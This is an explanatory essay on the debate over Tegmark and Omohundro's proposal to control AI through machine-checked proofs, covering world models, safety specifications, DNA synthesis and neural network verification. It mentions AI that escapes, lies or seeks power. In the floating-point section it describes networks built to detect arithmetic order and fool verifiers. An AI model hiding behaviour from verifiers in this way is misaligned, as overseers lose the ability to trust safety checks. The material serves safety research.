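# Can AI Be Made Provably Safe? The Critics of Tegmark and Omohundro's Proposal and the Replies

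## What Tegmark and Omohundro proposed, and how strong a guarantee they meant

Provably safe AI is a proposal to control artificial intelligence with mathematical proof. Powerful AI systems, and the dangerous machines within their reach, would act only when a proof showed that the action met requirements people had set. The founding text is Tegmark and Omohundro's short manifesto, *Provably safe systems* (September 2023). Max Tegmark is a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, and Steve Omohundro is a computer scientist at Beneficial AI Research. The institute's podcast interview, *Steve Omohundro on Provably Safe AGI* (2023), followed within weeks. Their subject is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual task at least as well as a person.

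In May 2024, Tegmark and Omohundro joined fifteen other researchers in publishing a broader proposal, which they called "guaranteed safe AI". This paper and the 2023 one differ in the strength of the guarantee they offer, and much of the later dispute arose because critics were responding to the 2023 paper while defenders relied on the 2024 one.

### What a proof about a program covers

Formal verification means proving by logical deduction that a system, as described in a formal language, always meets a stated requirement. For example, a program might be required to return the larger of two whole numbers, a and b. Its specification, the precise statement of what it must do, is that the result is at least a, at least b, and equal to one of the two. The program is a single line: if a ≥ b, return a; otherwise return b.

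A tester could run this on thousands of pairs and find no fault, but there are 2^128 possible pairs of 64-bit numbers, too many to test. A proof covers them all by considering the only two possible cases. If a ≥ b, the program returns a, which is one of the two numbers and no smaller than either. If a < b, it returns b, which is also one of the two numbers and no smaller than either.

A computer can check such an argument once someone has written it out in a formal language. The checker is a small program that confirms that every line follows from earlier lines by one of a short list of permitted inference rules. A false step fails the check no matter who wrote the proof or why. A proof in this form is called a proof certificate. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, that takes about 300 lines of Python.

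Tegmark (2023) gave a slightly larger example, which he called a toy, in *Provably Safe AI*, a talk from that December. He and a colleague trained a neural network to add binary numbers, used an automated tool to extract the network's learned method as Python code, and then proved in the verification language Dafny that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those absent from the training data.

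Suppose the first specification omitted its third clause. A program that returns |a| + |b| would satisfy the remaining clauses, since that sum is never smaller than either number, and the checker would accept the proof even though the program is useless. The proof also relies on a model of the machine in which comparing two numbers always gives the right answer. Attackers can make real memory chips violate that model, for instance by accessing some cells so often that bits flip in neighbouring ones. Quinn Dougherty, who supports formal methods and writes a newsletter on guaranteed safe AI, writes in *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* (2025) that a proof closes the gap between the program and its specification but leaves open the gap between the specification and the world. Nobody in this debate disputes that distinction, but they disagree about how far anyone can narrow the second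 gap.

### The September 2023 proposal

Tegmark and Omohundro want safeguards that hold against an AI, or a person using one, that is cleverer than the safeguards' designers. Such an opponent will look for situations that the testers didn't think of, so Tegmark and Omohundro consider passing evaluations necessary but not sufficient. They make the same complaint about reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a chatbot on people's preferences among its answers. This training makes bad behaviour rarer but doesn't eliminate it, and an attacker needs only what remains. Careful laboratories wouldn't be enough either, since anyone can download an open model and alter it for harmful ends.

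They also argue from logic. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that holds in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. From this and the fact that computers have a finite number of states, they conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a sufficiently powerful AI may well find. This reasoning is sound for the formal description of the machine, but a proof may be too long for anyone to find, and the theorem doesn't show that the axioms describe the actual machine.

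Their remedy has several layers. Proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis, is software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that running it will satisfy a given specification. Provably compliant hardware runs only such code and detects tampering. It might, for example, erase its cryptographic keys when someone opens the case. Provable contracts are rules that secure hardware checks before allowing a physical action. Without a valid proof, a drone would not fly, a graphics processor would not start a program, and a DNA synthesiser would not operate. Meta-contracts govern how people may change these contracts, perhaps by a precisely defined vote. Tegmark and Omohundro would begin with nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then extend the system to the processors that run AGI, the factories that make them, and the factories' supply chains.

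The plan depends on AI to write the proofs, because verifying even a small operating system has taken people enormous effort. People would keep control of the proof checker and, with AI help, the specification. AI would find the algorithms, write the code and search for the proof. The search is hard because the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with length, but it becomes much easier if the prover can split the goal into independent lemmas. If there are 2^(2n) candidate proofs of length 2n, two lemmas with proofs of length n have only 2^n + 2^n candidates in total. For n = 20, that is about two million instead of about a trillion. Tegmark and Omohundro expected language models to be good at this kind of splitting, but conceded that no AI of 2023 was powerful enough for the whole task.

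Tegmark and Omohundro make large claims for provably safe systems, which they call "the only path to controllable AGI" in their paper's subtitle. They write that such systems "could counteract each of the risks" in a published survey of catastrophic AI risks, which include bioterrorism, automated warfare and AI that seeks power for itself. However intelligent an AI is, they argue, "it can't do what's provably impossible". They say that anyone who wants an AGI that never lies, escapes or invents bioweapons should impose those requirements and never run a version without a proof that it meets them.

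The body of the paper is somewhat more guarded than its title. It calls the approach "likely the only way to avoid existential risk", and its summary says the approach "may be the only guaranteed solution to the control problem". Calling it the only guaranteed solution is a much weaker claim than the subtitle's, which presents it as the only solution.

### The wider version of May 2024

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, treat the 2023 proposal as one of seven central examples of a family of approaches. What the family shares is three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable certificate that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. Written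 out, the verifier establishes that

P_M(the system violates S) ≤ ε,

where M is the world model, S the specification and ε the risk that society has agreed to tolerate. A proof of perfect safety is the special case ε = 0, and even then the zero holds only inside M.

A footnote in the paper shows how much the guarantee depends on the model's accuracy. Suppose the verifier proves that a system never violates its specification over n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step. Even with a flawless proof, the guarantee for the real world is then only a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. Over a thousand steps, that comes to 99.9% if the error rate is one in a million, but about 37% if it is one in a thousand.

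Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would bring if it worked.

| Component | Bottom of the scale | Part of the way up | Top of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (levels 0–5) | No model; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | Level 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | No model, because the specification must hold in all possible worlds |
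| Safety specification (levels 0–7) | None | Level 3: hand-written rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise | A complete encoding of everything people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier (levels 0–10) | No quantitative guarantee | Level 4: automated search for inputs that make the system fail | A sound bound on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to check |

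They write that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8, 9 or 10. A level 8 verifier can run for a finite time and report how much of the system's possible behaviour it has not yet covered. A level 9 verifier gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which can be zero relative to the model.

This position is softer than the 2023 one in several ways. It accepts bounds as well as certainties. It is neutral about how developers build the AI, whereas Tegmark and Omohundro expected deployed systems generally not to be neural networks. It recommends a portfolio of methods and "defence in depth", meaning several layers of protection, with monitoring at run time in case the world model is wrong. It also says that guaranteed safe AI "may not be the only route".

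That last concession still involves a proof, because the alternative Dalrymple and colleagues have in mind is to extract an interpretable policy from a neural network and prove safety properties about that policy directly. They also argue that their approach is necessary and that the main alternatives are inadequate. They include testing in their portfolio, but they do not think testing alone is enough to show that a dangerous system is safe.

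### Zero failures, or a bounded chance of failure?

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) singles out two critiques as the most substantive. Nora Ammann co-wrote the 2024 paper and helped to coordinate it. The first critique is an August 2024 essay by Andrew Dickson, who argues from engineering practice that formal verification will not yield strong guarantees against the major AI threats in the near term. The second is Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024). Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a software-testing tool that about a million developers use. He likes formal verification and wants it in a portfolio of safety research, but he objects to over-claiming. In the discussion beneath Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI* (2024), he disclosed that he had declined to be a co-author of the 2024 paper, which he found "uncritically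 enthusiastic about formal verification and overly dismissive of other approaches".

Dickson objected that the advocates were, for the most part, claiming more than estimates. He wrote that they believe proofs can effectively guarantee "failure rates of 0%" for complex AI systems in the physical world. Agustín Martínez Suñé replied that this was neither accurate nor fair. In the 2024 paper, the safety specification may involve probabilities of harm, and the verifier may give a bound on the chance of failure instead of a proof that failure is impossible.

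Dickson conceded little. He pointed out that the 2023 paper hardly mentions probability before its closing list of challenge problems, and argued that the bounds would have to be very near zero anyway. If a DNA synthesiser has even a 1% chance of producing a dangerous pathogen, the guarantee is of little interest, since one failure may be a catastrophe and hostile users will be trying to cause it. He also suspected that a weak guarantee would take almost as much modelling as a strong one, and he invited counterexamples.

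Dickson is right about the 2023 text. It uses the language of impossibility, compares the guarantees of compliant hardware to immutable laws of physics, and lists proofs that "undesirable outcomes have probabilities below specified limits" as something still to develop. Tegmark's talk three months later supports both an absolute and a probabilistic reading. He wanted harm to be impossible under the laws of physics, but the law he called for would ban AGI without "quantitative safety bounds at least". He compared this to drug regulation, where nobody expects a side-effect rate of zero.

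The 2024 paper by Dalrymple and colleagues supports Martínez Suñé. It takes bridges as a model of progress, and their failure rate fell but did not reach zero. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, compared with fewer than 0.4% per decade once engineers understood the theory better. Dickson was also wrong to say that a level 0 verifier technically counts as guaranteed safe AI, because such a verifier gives no quantitative guarantee and the paper's definition requires one.

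His argument about adversaries is stronger, but it holds only for some probabilities. If a filter wrongly passes one input in a million, the risk per use is one in a million for random inputs but close to one when an opponent can search for the bad input. By contrast, if a secret 128-bit key is truly random and nothing about it leaks, a trillion guesses succeed with a probability below one in 10^26, however clever the guesser. Omohundro drew this distinction himself in the discussion with Hatfield-Dodds, saying that ordinary probability suffices only for events the adversary cannot influence. So a bound on the risk can be worth having against an adversary, provided that it holds for the worst input the adversary could choose.

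Looser bounds might also be useful in combination. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two components fail independently, each with probability at most 1/n, both fail together with probability at most 1/n². Two such layers, each with a 1% failure rate, would fail together one time in ten thousand. But an intelligent attacker will look for a trick that defeats both layers at once, so their failures are no longer independent. For the most serious threats, Dickson's demand for near-certainty seems correct, and asking for bounded risk instead of zero risk eases the task less than Martínez Suñé's reply might suggest.

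### From safe AI to safe infrastructure

In the same month, August 2024, Omohundro and Ben Goldhaber, another co-author of the 2024 paper, described the aim differently, as building infrastructure "invulnerable to AI attacks". In a reply to a reader beneath Dickson's essay, Omohundro said this would require software without security holes, cryptography that resists mathematical attack, hardware that leaks no signals to hostile sensors and social mechanisms that resist manipulation. The method is to specify a class of adversaries and design the system so that none of them can break a stated safety criterion. He claimed that if a system does guarantee a property, there is a proof of it, and that making the proof explicit has many benefits. He denied ever claiming that formal methods could deliver any safety property one might want. He also accepted that physical failures will happen, and that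 the task is to bound their probability and limit the damage.

The 2023 paper already included some of this, such as contracts for laboratories and chip factories. There is now less talk of an AGI that provably never lies. One reader of Goldhaber and Omohundro's essay remarked that proving a voting system correct is a much less ambitious goal, which makes it more feasible but does nothing about AI-created bioweapons, so it could hardly replace a pause in AI development. Omohundro answered that only the initial stage was so modest, and that anything more ambitious would need an unbreakable hardware layer beneath it.

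Others were content with a more modest goal. Dougherty had spent years telling people that formal verification was not the answer, thinking of a crude version in which someone writes human values down as a specification and proves that the AI obeys it. In *July 2024 welcome edition*, Dougherty (2024) attributed the change of mind to the "swiss cheese matter-of-degree mindset" of the newer proposals. The image comes from safety engineering, where each layer of protection has holes, but the holes in a stack of layers seldom line up. By October 2025 Dougherty was presenting verified software as one such layer. A proof that SSH, the standard program for remote login, has no exploitable flaw would leave an escaped AI with one fewer route, though it would not make the AI safe. Hatfield-Dodds's portfolio is similar.

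According to Dougherty, Omohundro wrote in an email that he would rather try to close the gap between the specification and the world than fully embrace defence in depth.

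## Can the physical world be modelled and safety specified well enough?

Omohundro hopes to close the gap between the specification and the world. This requires a world model good enough to rely on and a safety specification that means what its writers intended. In his essay, Dickson mainly disputes that the first requirement can be met, and three of his five challenges concern modelling the world.

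### Dickson's case against modelling the world

Dickson's first challenge is that proofs concern symbols and not the world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to prove that the design of a landing computer had no bugs for any legal input. The proof did not cover a short circuit, a defective transistor or the descent through the Martian atmosphere. Dickson notes that about half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would cut the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

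Dickson also makes a comparison with self-driving cars, because lives and a great deal of money depend on them. Their engineers use formal methods, but apply them to the car's internal picture of the road. Noisy sensors and fallible machine-learned perception produce that picture, which may be wrong even about how many other road users there are. No manufacturer provides a proof that its car won't crash. Dickson concludes that we can expect, at most, guarantees about rough approximations of the world over short periods.

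The Mars figures show how much verified software leaves uncovered, but they don't show that the rest can't be proved, because nobody at the laboratory tried. A reader of Dickson's essay offered a partial counterexample in ACAS X, an aircraft collision-warning system adopted by American regulators. By 2015, researchers had proved properties of it using a model of how aircraft move. Another reader looked up the proof and found that it covered only part of the problem and assumed that aircraft obey their controls and have no mechanical faults. So researchers can prove things about moving objects, but only under physical assumptions that someone has to check by other means.

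Dickson's second challenge is that the gravest threats are too complex to model. All of them eventually involve people, so he thinks a precise model would have to include human bodies and minds. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single cell of two billion atoms, and they chose a "minimal" cell to make the task easier. A human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells, and the effects of a new virus may take years to appear. He thinks misinformation would be even harder to model. A chatbot's developer can't know whether an answer will end up in a political speech or a private email, so can't know whose mind to model. Even a genuine photograph can mislead when someone presents it out of context.

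The third challenge is that nobody can collect the data such a model would need to start from. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole. The map covered roughly 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses and took up 1.4 petabytes, so at that rate a whole brain would take up 1.4 million petabytes. People had corrected the map by hand for only a few per cent of the cells, and one of the scientists said that a map of an entire brain was unlikely within the next few decades. Dalrymple and colleagues had acknowledged the problem of initial conditions in a footnote, and proposed to infer the missing facts from observation and treat the remaining uncertainty conservatively. Dickson complained that this is often the hardest and most expensive part of modelling a real system, and that it should not have been left to a footnote.

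### The reply from physics

Dickson had also written that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Omohundro answered that physics does have one. He cited the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that the Standard Model and Einstein's general relativity together account for everything in ordinary human experience. The Standard Model describes the known particles and all the forces except gravity, which general relativity describes. Carroll excludes black holes, neutron stars, the early universe and energies above 10^11 electron volts. A chemical bond involves less than 10 electron volts, so everyday chemistry is far below that limit. Omohundro added that each branch of engineering has its own models, based on physics and experiment, and that researchers have begun to write such models in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs.

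One reader offered to bet against Carroll. His stronger objection was that engineers don't derive their models from the fundamental laws. They use different simplifications for optical fibres, friction and semiconductors, fit them to experiments, and then overbuild to reduce the effects of whatever the simplifications leave out. He argued that someone who knew quantum field theory but had never seen water freeze could not predict how it freezes under pressure.

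Another reader, who had worked on molecular simulations, sided with Carroll. This reader argued that a simulation based on the Standard Model alone would give the right freezing point if computing power were unlimited, and that physicists know what they are leaving out at each step of approximation. The reader added that supercomputers seem able to calculate the behaviour of only about two protons or neutrons directly from the theory of quarks, whereas the nucleus of an oxygen atom contains sixteen. The reader probably agreed with the sceptic about whether any of this helps formal verification.

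Carroll claims that no undiscovered law will upset predictions about everyday matter. Even if he is right, this doesn't help Omohundro much, because a safety proof that started from the known laws would need a proved limit on the error at every step from particles up to a bridge or a cell. For many of those steps, physicists have good experimental evidence but no proof. Omohundro himself named two gaps in the derivation, including the step from individual particles to the statistical behaviour of a gas. He would add the missing assumptions as axioms and watch for an adversary able to violate them. Dickson's points about complexity and data would still apply even if every axiom were true.

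### Bounds instead of predictions

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* offers a reply that doesn't rely on Carroll. It accepts that every model differs from the world, but argues that a safety proof needs an accurate model, not an exact one. For example, a model that puts a temperature somewhere below 50 degrees is vague, but it is never wrong if the temperature never reaches 50. Such a model is called a sound overapproximation, meaning that it includes everything that can happen and may also include things that cannot.

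A mass on a spring shows how this avoids the problem of initial conditions. Omohundro mentioned the same system to a reader who had objected that nobody can compute the future of complicated systems very far ahead. Suppose the mass slides on a smooth table and the spring has a stiffness of 4 newtons per metre. Nobody knows how heavy the mass is, where it starts or how fast it is moving. All anyone knows is that its total energy is at most 8 joules. That energy is the sum of the energy of motion and the energy stored in the spring:

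½mv² + ½kx² ≤ 8,

where m is the mass, v its speed, k the stiffness and x the distance from rest. The energy of motion is never negative, so ½ × 4 × x² ≤ 8. Hence x² ≤ 4, and the mass never moves more than 2 metres from rest, however long anyone waits. The bound survives a good deal of ignorance. Friction only removes energy, and a stiffer spring only shortens the swing.

It no longer holds if an adversary can add energy. A push that adds 10 joules brings the total to 18, and the mass can then travel 3 metres. Someone who keeps pushing in time with the motion can take it as far as the spring will stretch. An adversary could also supply a weaker spring beforehand. With a stiffness of 1 newton per metre, the original 8 joules can carry the mass 4 metres. In the discussion beneath *Provably Safe AI*, Omohundro gave a similar warning about steel beams that an attacker has weakened during manufacture.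 The remedy is to include the adversary in the model. If nobody can add more than W joules in total, the mass stays within √((8 + W)/2) metres of rest. But someone then has to justify W, which depends on walls, guards and supply chains as much as on springs.

So Dickson is wrong to suppose that a guarantee always requires complete data about the starting state. But the spring is an easy case because one conserved quantity, energy, limits everything the mass can do, and nobody has found a comparable quantity for harm to a human body. A model that allows anything to happen is trivially sound, but nobody can use it to prove anything safe. In a comment on Ammann's essay, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that sound and useful models are feasible here, and asked for a demonstration project instead of more papers.

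Ammann gives one working example of a simplified model, a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind. The contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat was the hardest thing to simulate, and the engineers found that adding three springs to the simulation worked well enough for the robot to beat most human players. But she notes that this simplification has no certified limit on its error. The example is evidence that a rough model can be useful, which Dickson never denied, but not that anyone can prove a rough model sound.

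She would also have a monitor compare the model's predictions with what happens, and switch to a more cautious controller when the two diverge. Hatfield-Dodds thought monitoring was an excellent idea, but that it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. That seems unfair, because the guarantee holds only while the model is accurate, and the monitor checks whether it is. However, the monitor may raise the alarm only after irreversible harm has begun.

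Modellers also have to decide how much detail to include. Omohundro asked why engineers had not designed the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, and the container ship that struck it in 2024, to withstand the ship's loss of power. The bridge collapsed and six people died. One reader wondered how anyone could prove that a ship will not lose power. The proof is hopeless at the level of basic physics but trivial for a circuit diagram, which assumes that power sources never fail. Another reader pointed out that a ship also needs managers who approve the safety features, builders who follow the design and a crew that follows the manual, and that a proof about the design covers none of them. Omohundro agreed that this is true today, but he made a forecast about the whole economy. He expects robots to do much of the physical work in future, with a formal model of each machine from its raw materials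 to its maintenance, which would bring those steps within reach of proof.

### DNA synthesis as a test case

Machines that make DNA to order come up in nearly every round of this dispute, and supporters have changed what they would prove about them over time. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that AI for biochemical design would not synthesise designs "unless they were provably safe for humans". Taken literally, this requires a proof that a given sequence will not harm people. Dickson objected that a sequence could do harm in many ways, and that a precise answer for even one of them would require simulating the whole body over years. Hatfield-Dodds said that the proposal would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He pointed out that biologists don't know what all of human DNA does, and that about 40% of the RNA is unknown.

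Omohundro later replied that he and Tegmark had assumed a list of permitted sequences, drawn up for instance by a biosafety board, and a machine that makes nothing else. He said they had never proposed a system that would judge automatically which sequences are safe. In an earlier version of this reply, a governing body would sign each approved sequence cryptographically and the machine would check the signature. This is hard to find in the 2023 sentence about designs, so the critics had read the text fairly. But the newer proposal is far more feasible, because the proof would involve only software, cryptography and hardware, not biology. It would show that no sequence ever leaves the machine without a valid approval. The proof would not prevent harm if the board approved a dangerous sequence by mistake, though it would still be valid.

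Ammann keeps some biology in the proof but asks only whether a virus can infect people at all, which is an easier question than Dickson's. She agrees that predicting exactly how ill a virus would make someone is impossible. Showing that it cannot infect people would only require comparing each protein it codes for with each protein on the surface of human cells, and modelling whether any pair could let the virus in. The model would cover a patch of membrane with a radius of 100 nanometres, not a whole body. The test is meant to be a sound overapproximation, which means it should catch every virus that can infect people but would also block some useful gene therapies, because they have to enter cells to work.

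This would prove that a sequence cannot help anything enter human cells, according to a particular model of how proteins interact. The proof would still be sound if the model flagged too many sequences, though that would hinder medicine, but it would be worthless if the model missed even one way into cells. Dickson's remark that sequences can do harm in more than one way applies here too. Ammann would combine the scheme with a store of antibodies against the proteins it flags, but she admits that the scheme is too hard for current capabilities. For now the approved list is the stronger proposal, and it works by leaving the biological question to people.

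### Saying what safety means

Even a perfect model of the world would not settle what to forbid. One reader of Dickson's essay, a self-described great proponent of proof-carrying code, thought it realistic to prove that a program behaves as its author wants, even under attack. Proving that the program is no threat to anything else is a different task, because it might send a series of ordinary requests that trigger an unknown bug in an old database server somewhere on the internet. Forbidding the program to affect anything would prevent this but make the program useless, while a rule that permits harmless effects has to define harm for systems its author has never seen. The reader knew of no technique that comes close to doing this, and expected biology to be much harder than software.

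Omohundro's emphasis on infrastructure offers a way round this problem, which is to prove that the server is safe rather than that every visiting program is harmless. If no request can make the server misbehave, it doesn't matter what the visiting program is designed to do. By the reader's own account, extrapolating from current methods, that kind of proof should be achievable. But it protects only systems that someone has rebuilt and verified, so it doesn't help with people, who can't be rebuilt. Omohundro also accepted that older systems will remain vulnerable during a transition that "may involve great hardship and loss of life".

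Omohundro also argued that engineers already have good specifications. The world has some five million bridges, many of them centuries old, and collapses are rare enough to make the news. He proposed writing the engineers' design rules in Lean, so that an AI designing a bridge would also have to prove that it had followed them. A reader replied that the rules work because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand. A designer who wanted it to collapse could search for a design that satisfies every rule and still falls down, and the reader expected to find one easily.

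Omohundro granted that current engineering practice would probably not withstand powerful adversaries. He still saw value in a proof that a design follows the rules, because anyone can check it without trusting the engineer. Such a proof does help guard against carelessness and corruption. To protect against a hostile designer, he would work through all the adversary's possible actions, ruling out one region at a time by proving it safe. But for a bridge, this requires a model of everything that can make it fail, so specifying safety again depends on the difficult task of modelling the world.

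The history of cryptography suggests that good specifications can take a long time to develop. In the discussion beneath *Provably Safe AI*, Wei Dai drew on his experience of provable security, in which cryptographers define precisely what an attacker can do and what it means for a system to be secure, then prove that the system meets the definition. He recalled that the field took decades to define and refine concepts that seem much simpler than AI-driven attacks on society, and he couldn't see where Omohundro's optimism came from. Cryptographers also had the advantage that their objects were purely mathematical. Omohundro has said that they too rely on unproved assumptions, such as the existence of functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse, and he recommends their habit of reducing many assumptions to a few standard ones. This is sensible advice for working with an existing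 definition, but it doesn't address Dai's worry about how to find one.

In the same discussion, Hatfield-Dodds asked the supporters, as an exercise, to write a world model and a safety specification for a biology laboratory. These had to block unsafe outcomes without blocking the research of Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist who works on altering wild populations and preventing pandemics. This is hard because protective and dangerous work can use the same methods and materials and differ mainly in purpose and surroundings. Hatfield-Dodds sees safety as a property of a whole system, including the people in it.

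Ammann would specify safety for one use at a time rather than define it in general. She would list the conditions a system must never enter and state separately what it should achieve. For a power grid, the list might include voltages and line loads beyond set limits. AI tools could search for surprising cases that a draft specification permits, so that people can fix the draft before relying on it. She also argues that nearly every approach to AI safety faces a gap between what people mean and what they write down, and that a formal specification at least lets anyone inspect the wording. These measures make mistakes easier to find but don't show that all of them have been found, and an AI searching for a loophole could exploit a single remaining mistake.

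She accepts considerable limits on the approach's scope. It suits domains that scientists understand well and that are not dominated by chaotic behaviour, such as electrical grids and supply chains. It is less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do, unless there are so many people that their differences average out. She does not think it a promising way to build safe chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety in it. That rules out an AGI that provably never lies, one of the promises of 2023. This limit also fits awkwardly with her own account of the AI systems the approach is for, which include some that may be able to exploit human psychology. When a reader asked what a sound overapproximation of human psychology would look like, another suggested assuming that no message below a certain number of bits can manipulate a person, but admitted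 that nobody knows the number.

Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when arguing that the method works, but about dangerous general AI when arguing that it matters. Ammann answers that many narrow guarantees could add up. If software, power grids and water supplies were verified, a hostile AI, or a person using one, would have fewer ways to cause a catastrophe, even if nobody could prove anything about what the AI says to people.

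## Can a neural network be verified, or kept behind a checker?

Even with a perfect world model and specification, a verifier would have to reason about the AI system itself. A neural network is a long series of multiplications and additions, and its weights, the numbers it multiplies by, come from training rather than from a programmer. In his talk, Hatfield-Dodds called these weights "completely intractable to reason about". Even a very small model has a few billion of them, which he considers far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Computers also round floating-point numbers to a fixed number of digits, and he said that anyone who treats them as exact real numbers will reach conclusions that are "completely irrelevant".

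### Interval bounds and why they blow up

A verifier has to cover a range of inputs at once. The simplest way is to replace each input with an interval that contains it and do the calculation on the intervals. If a lies in [0, 1] and b in [2, 3], then a + b lies in [2, 4]. If the final interval is within the safe range, every input in the starting intervals is safe.

Omohundro suggested this method in his exchange with Hatfield-Dodds and gave an example of how it fails. If x lies in [0, 1], x − x is always 0. But the naive method treats the two x's as if they could differ, so it calculates a minimum of 0 − 1 and a maximum of 1 − 0, giving the range [−1, 1].

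The excess grows when a calculation has many steps. Suppose x and y each lie in [−1, 1], and we rotate the pair by 45 degrees, which replaces it with

((x − y)/√2, (x + y)/√2).

A rotation doesn't change the pair's distance from the origin, which is at most √2, so no true value exceeds 1.42. The naive method puts x − y in [−2, 2] and, after dividing by √2, gets [−√2, √2]. Each further rotation multiplies the bound by √2. Forty rotations of 45 degrees make five full turns and return the pair to where it started, but the bound has by then grown to (√2)^40 = 2^20, or about a million.

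Neural networks are prone to the same problem because each layer feeds the same numbers into many sums. One participant in the discussion expected interval bounds for a model such as Llama 3, with 405 billion parameters, to be too wide to rule anything out.

One of the two remedies Omohundro named is to track correlations. If the verifier records each value as a combination of the original x and y, then after forty rotations the record is x and y, and the bound is exactly 1. But networks also contain steps that are not sums. The most common, called ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, so the verifier must either approximate it or treat the negative and positive cases separately. Fifty such steps can produce 2^50 cases, about a thousand trillion.

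The other remedy is to split the input. Cutting [0, 1] into ten pieces shrinks the bound on x − x to [−0.1, 0.1] but takes ten calculations. But a small colour image consists of 3,072 numbers, and even halving each range gives 2^3072 combinations. The same participant replied to Omohundro that tracking all possible correlations takes exponential time too. Practical verifiers combine the two remedies and try to use few splits.

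### What verifiers could prove in 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the July results of an annual competition between these tools. Each tool receives a network, a property and a time limit, and must either prove the property or find an input that violates it. Many of the properties concern robustness, meaning that small changes to a particular image don't change the label the network gives it.

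The winner, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties of VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Some of those properties allowed all 150,528 input values to vary. VGGNet-16 is large for the field, but about a twentieth the size of a language model with three billion parameters.

Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, are much harder to verify. The competition's two vision transformers have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and classify about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The property let each colour value change by 1/255, one step on the usual scale, and the winner proved 123 of the 200 cases. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200, but a tool that always answered "safe" would have scored just as well, because the benchmark's designers had removed most of the cases where the property was false. On other benchmarks, the organisers penalised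 ACT ten times for wrong or unsupported answers.

Verifiers can prove more than robustness when the network is small. One benchmark contains 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, each with five inputs and 300 neurons. When researchers first tried its 186 cases, some took days and others never finished. Three tools now settle every case in under two minutes, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. Another benchmark requires a controller to be safe in every state it could be in, not just in states near some example. The networks in that benchmark have at most about 4,000 parameters. The competition's sentence-classification benchmark, safeNLP, also uses networks of about 4,000 parameters. They take as input 30 numbers that a language model computes from a sentence, and the proof doesn't cover the language model.

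Some researchers hope to shorten proofs by first working out how a network does its job. Anyone can prove a model's accuracy on a set of examples by running it on all of them, but such a proof is as long as the calculation. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) notes that earlier attempts at shorter proofs covered toy transformers and that people had to write each proof by hand. The new method builds the proof from a crosscoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features. If ε bounds the error entering a layer, and K is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference, the error leaving it is at most

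Kε + the layer's own error.

The errors can therefore compound from layer to layer, much as they did in the rotations. For a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, the bound on the whole model is vacuous, but the bound on a single layer of one type isn't.

According to *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), complete verifiers, which can in principle settle every case, scale poorly to the attention layers that transformers rely on. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports that two lines of research on guarantees about a network's inner workings still operate on small models. Hatfield-Dodds's objection about size therefore still holds for large language models. Choosing a property to prove is another obstacle. A robustness proof covers images close to a given picture, but nobody has written down which of a chatbot's possible answers would help someone build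 a weapon.

### Real numbers and rounded numbers

His objection about floating-point numbers has since gained support. Computers round after each operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. In the common double-precision format, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 comes to 0, because the computer loses the 1 when it rounds the first sum, but 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 comes to 1. Parallel processors may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next.

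Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, proved that a property verified for the real-number version of a network can fail in the version that runs. They then built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour in response, and these networks fooled every verifier they tested. An attacker who knows enough about the machines that will run a network could hide harmful behaviour in this way.

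Omohundro had argued that unpredictable hardware is no barrier, since the number formats have exact definitions and a proof only has to cover every result they permit. That is right in principle, and if a proof leaves a margin larger than any possible rounding error, the rounding doesn't invalidate it. "Completely irrelevant" was therefore too strong. But Szász and colleagues argue that covering every result takes significantly more computation. And if some order of addition does make the network misbehave, the safety claim is false, so a better theorem prover wouldn't help. They mention fixed-point arithmetic, which has bounded rounding errors, as a possible solution, but it would require developers to change how they run their networks.

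### Extracting the algorithm

Tegmark would avoid verifying the network itself. He and Omohundro argue that neural networks learn well because training can improve them through many small adjustments, which is impossible with ordinary code. Once training has found a good algorithm, they see no need to keep it as a network. Someone could extract it, rewrite it as ordinary code, prove the code correct and run that instead. Tegmark and Omohundro expect no loss of performance.

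One advantage of this approach is that the extraction doesn't have to be faithful to the network, because the proof is about the code that will actually run. If the extraction tool makes a mistake, the code will fail its proof or work badly, but it won't have a false guarantee.
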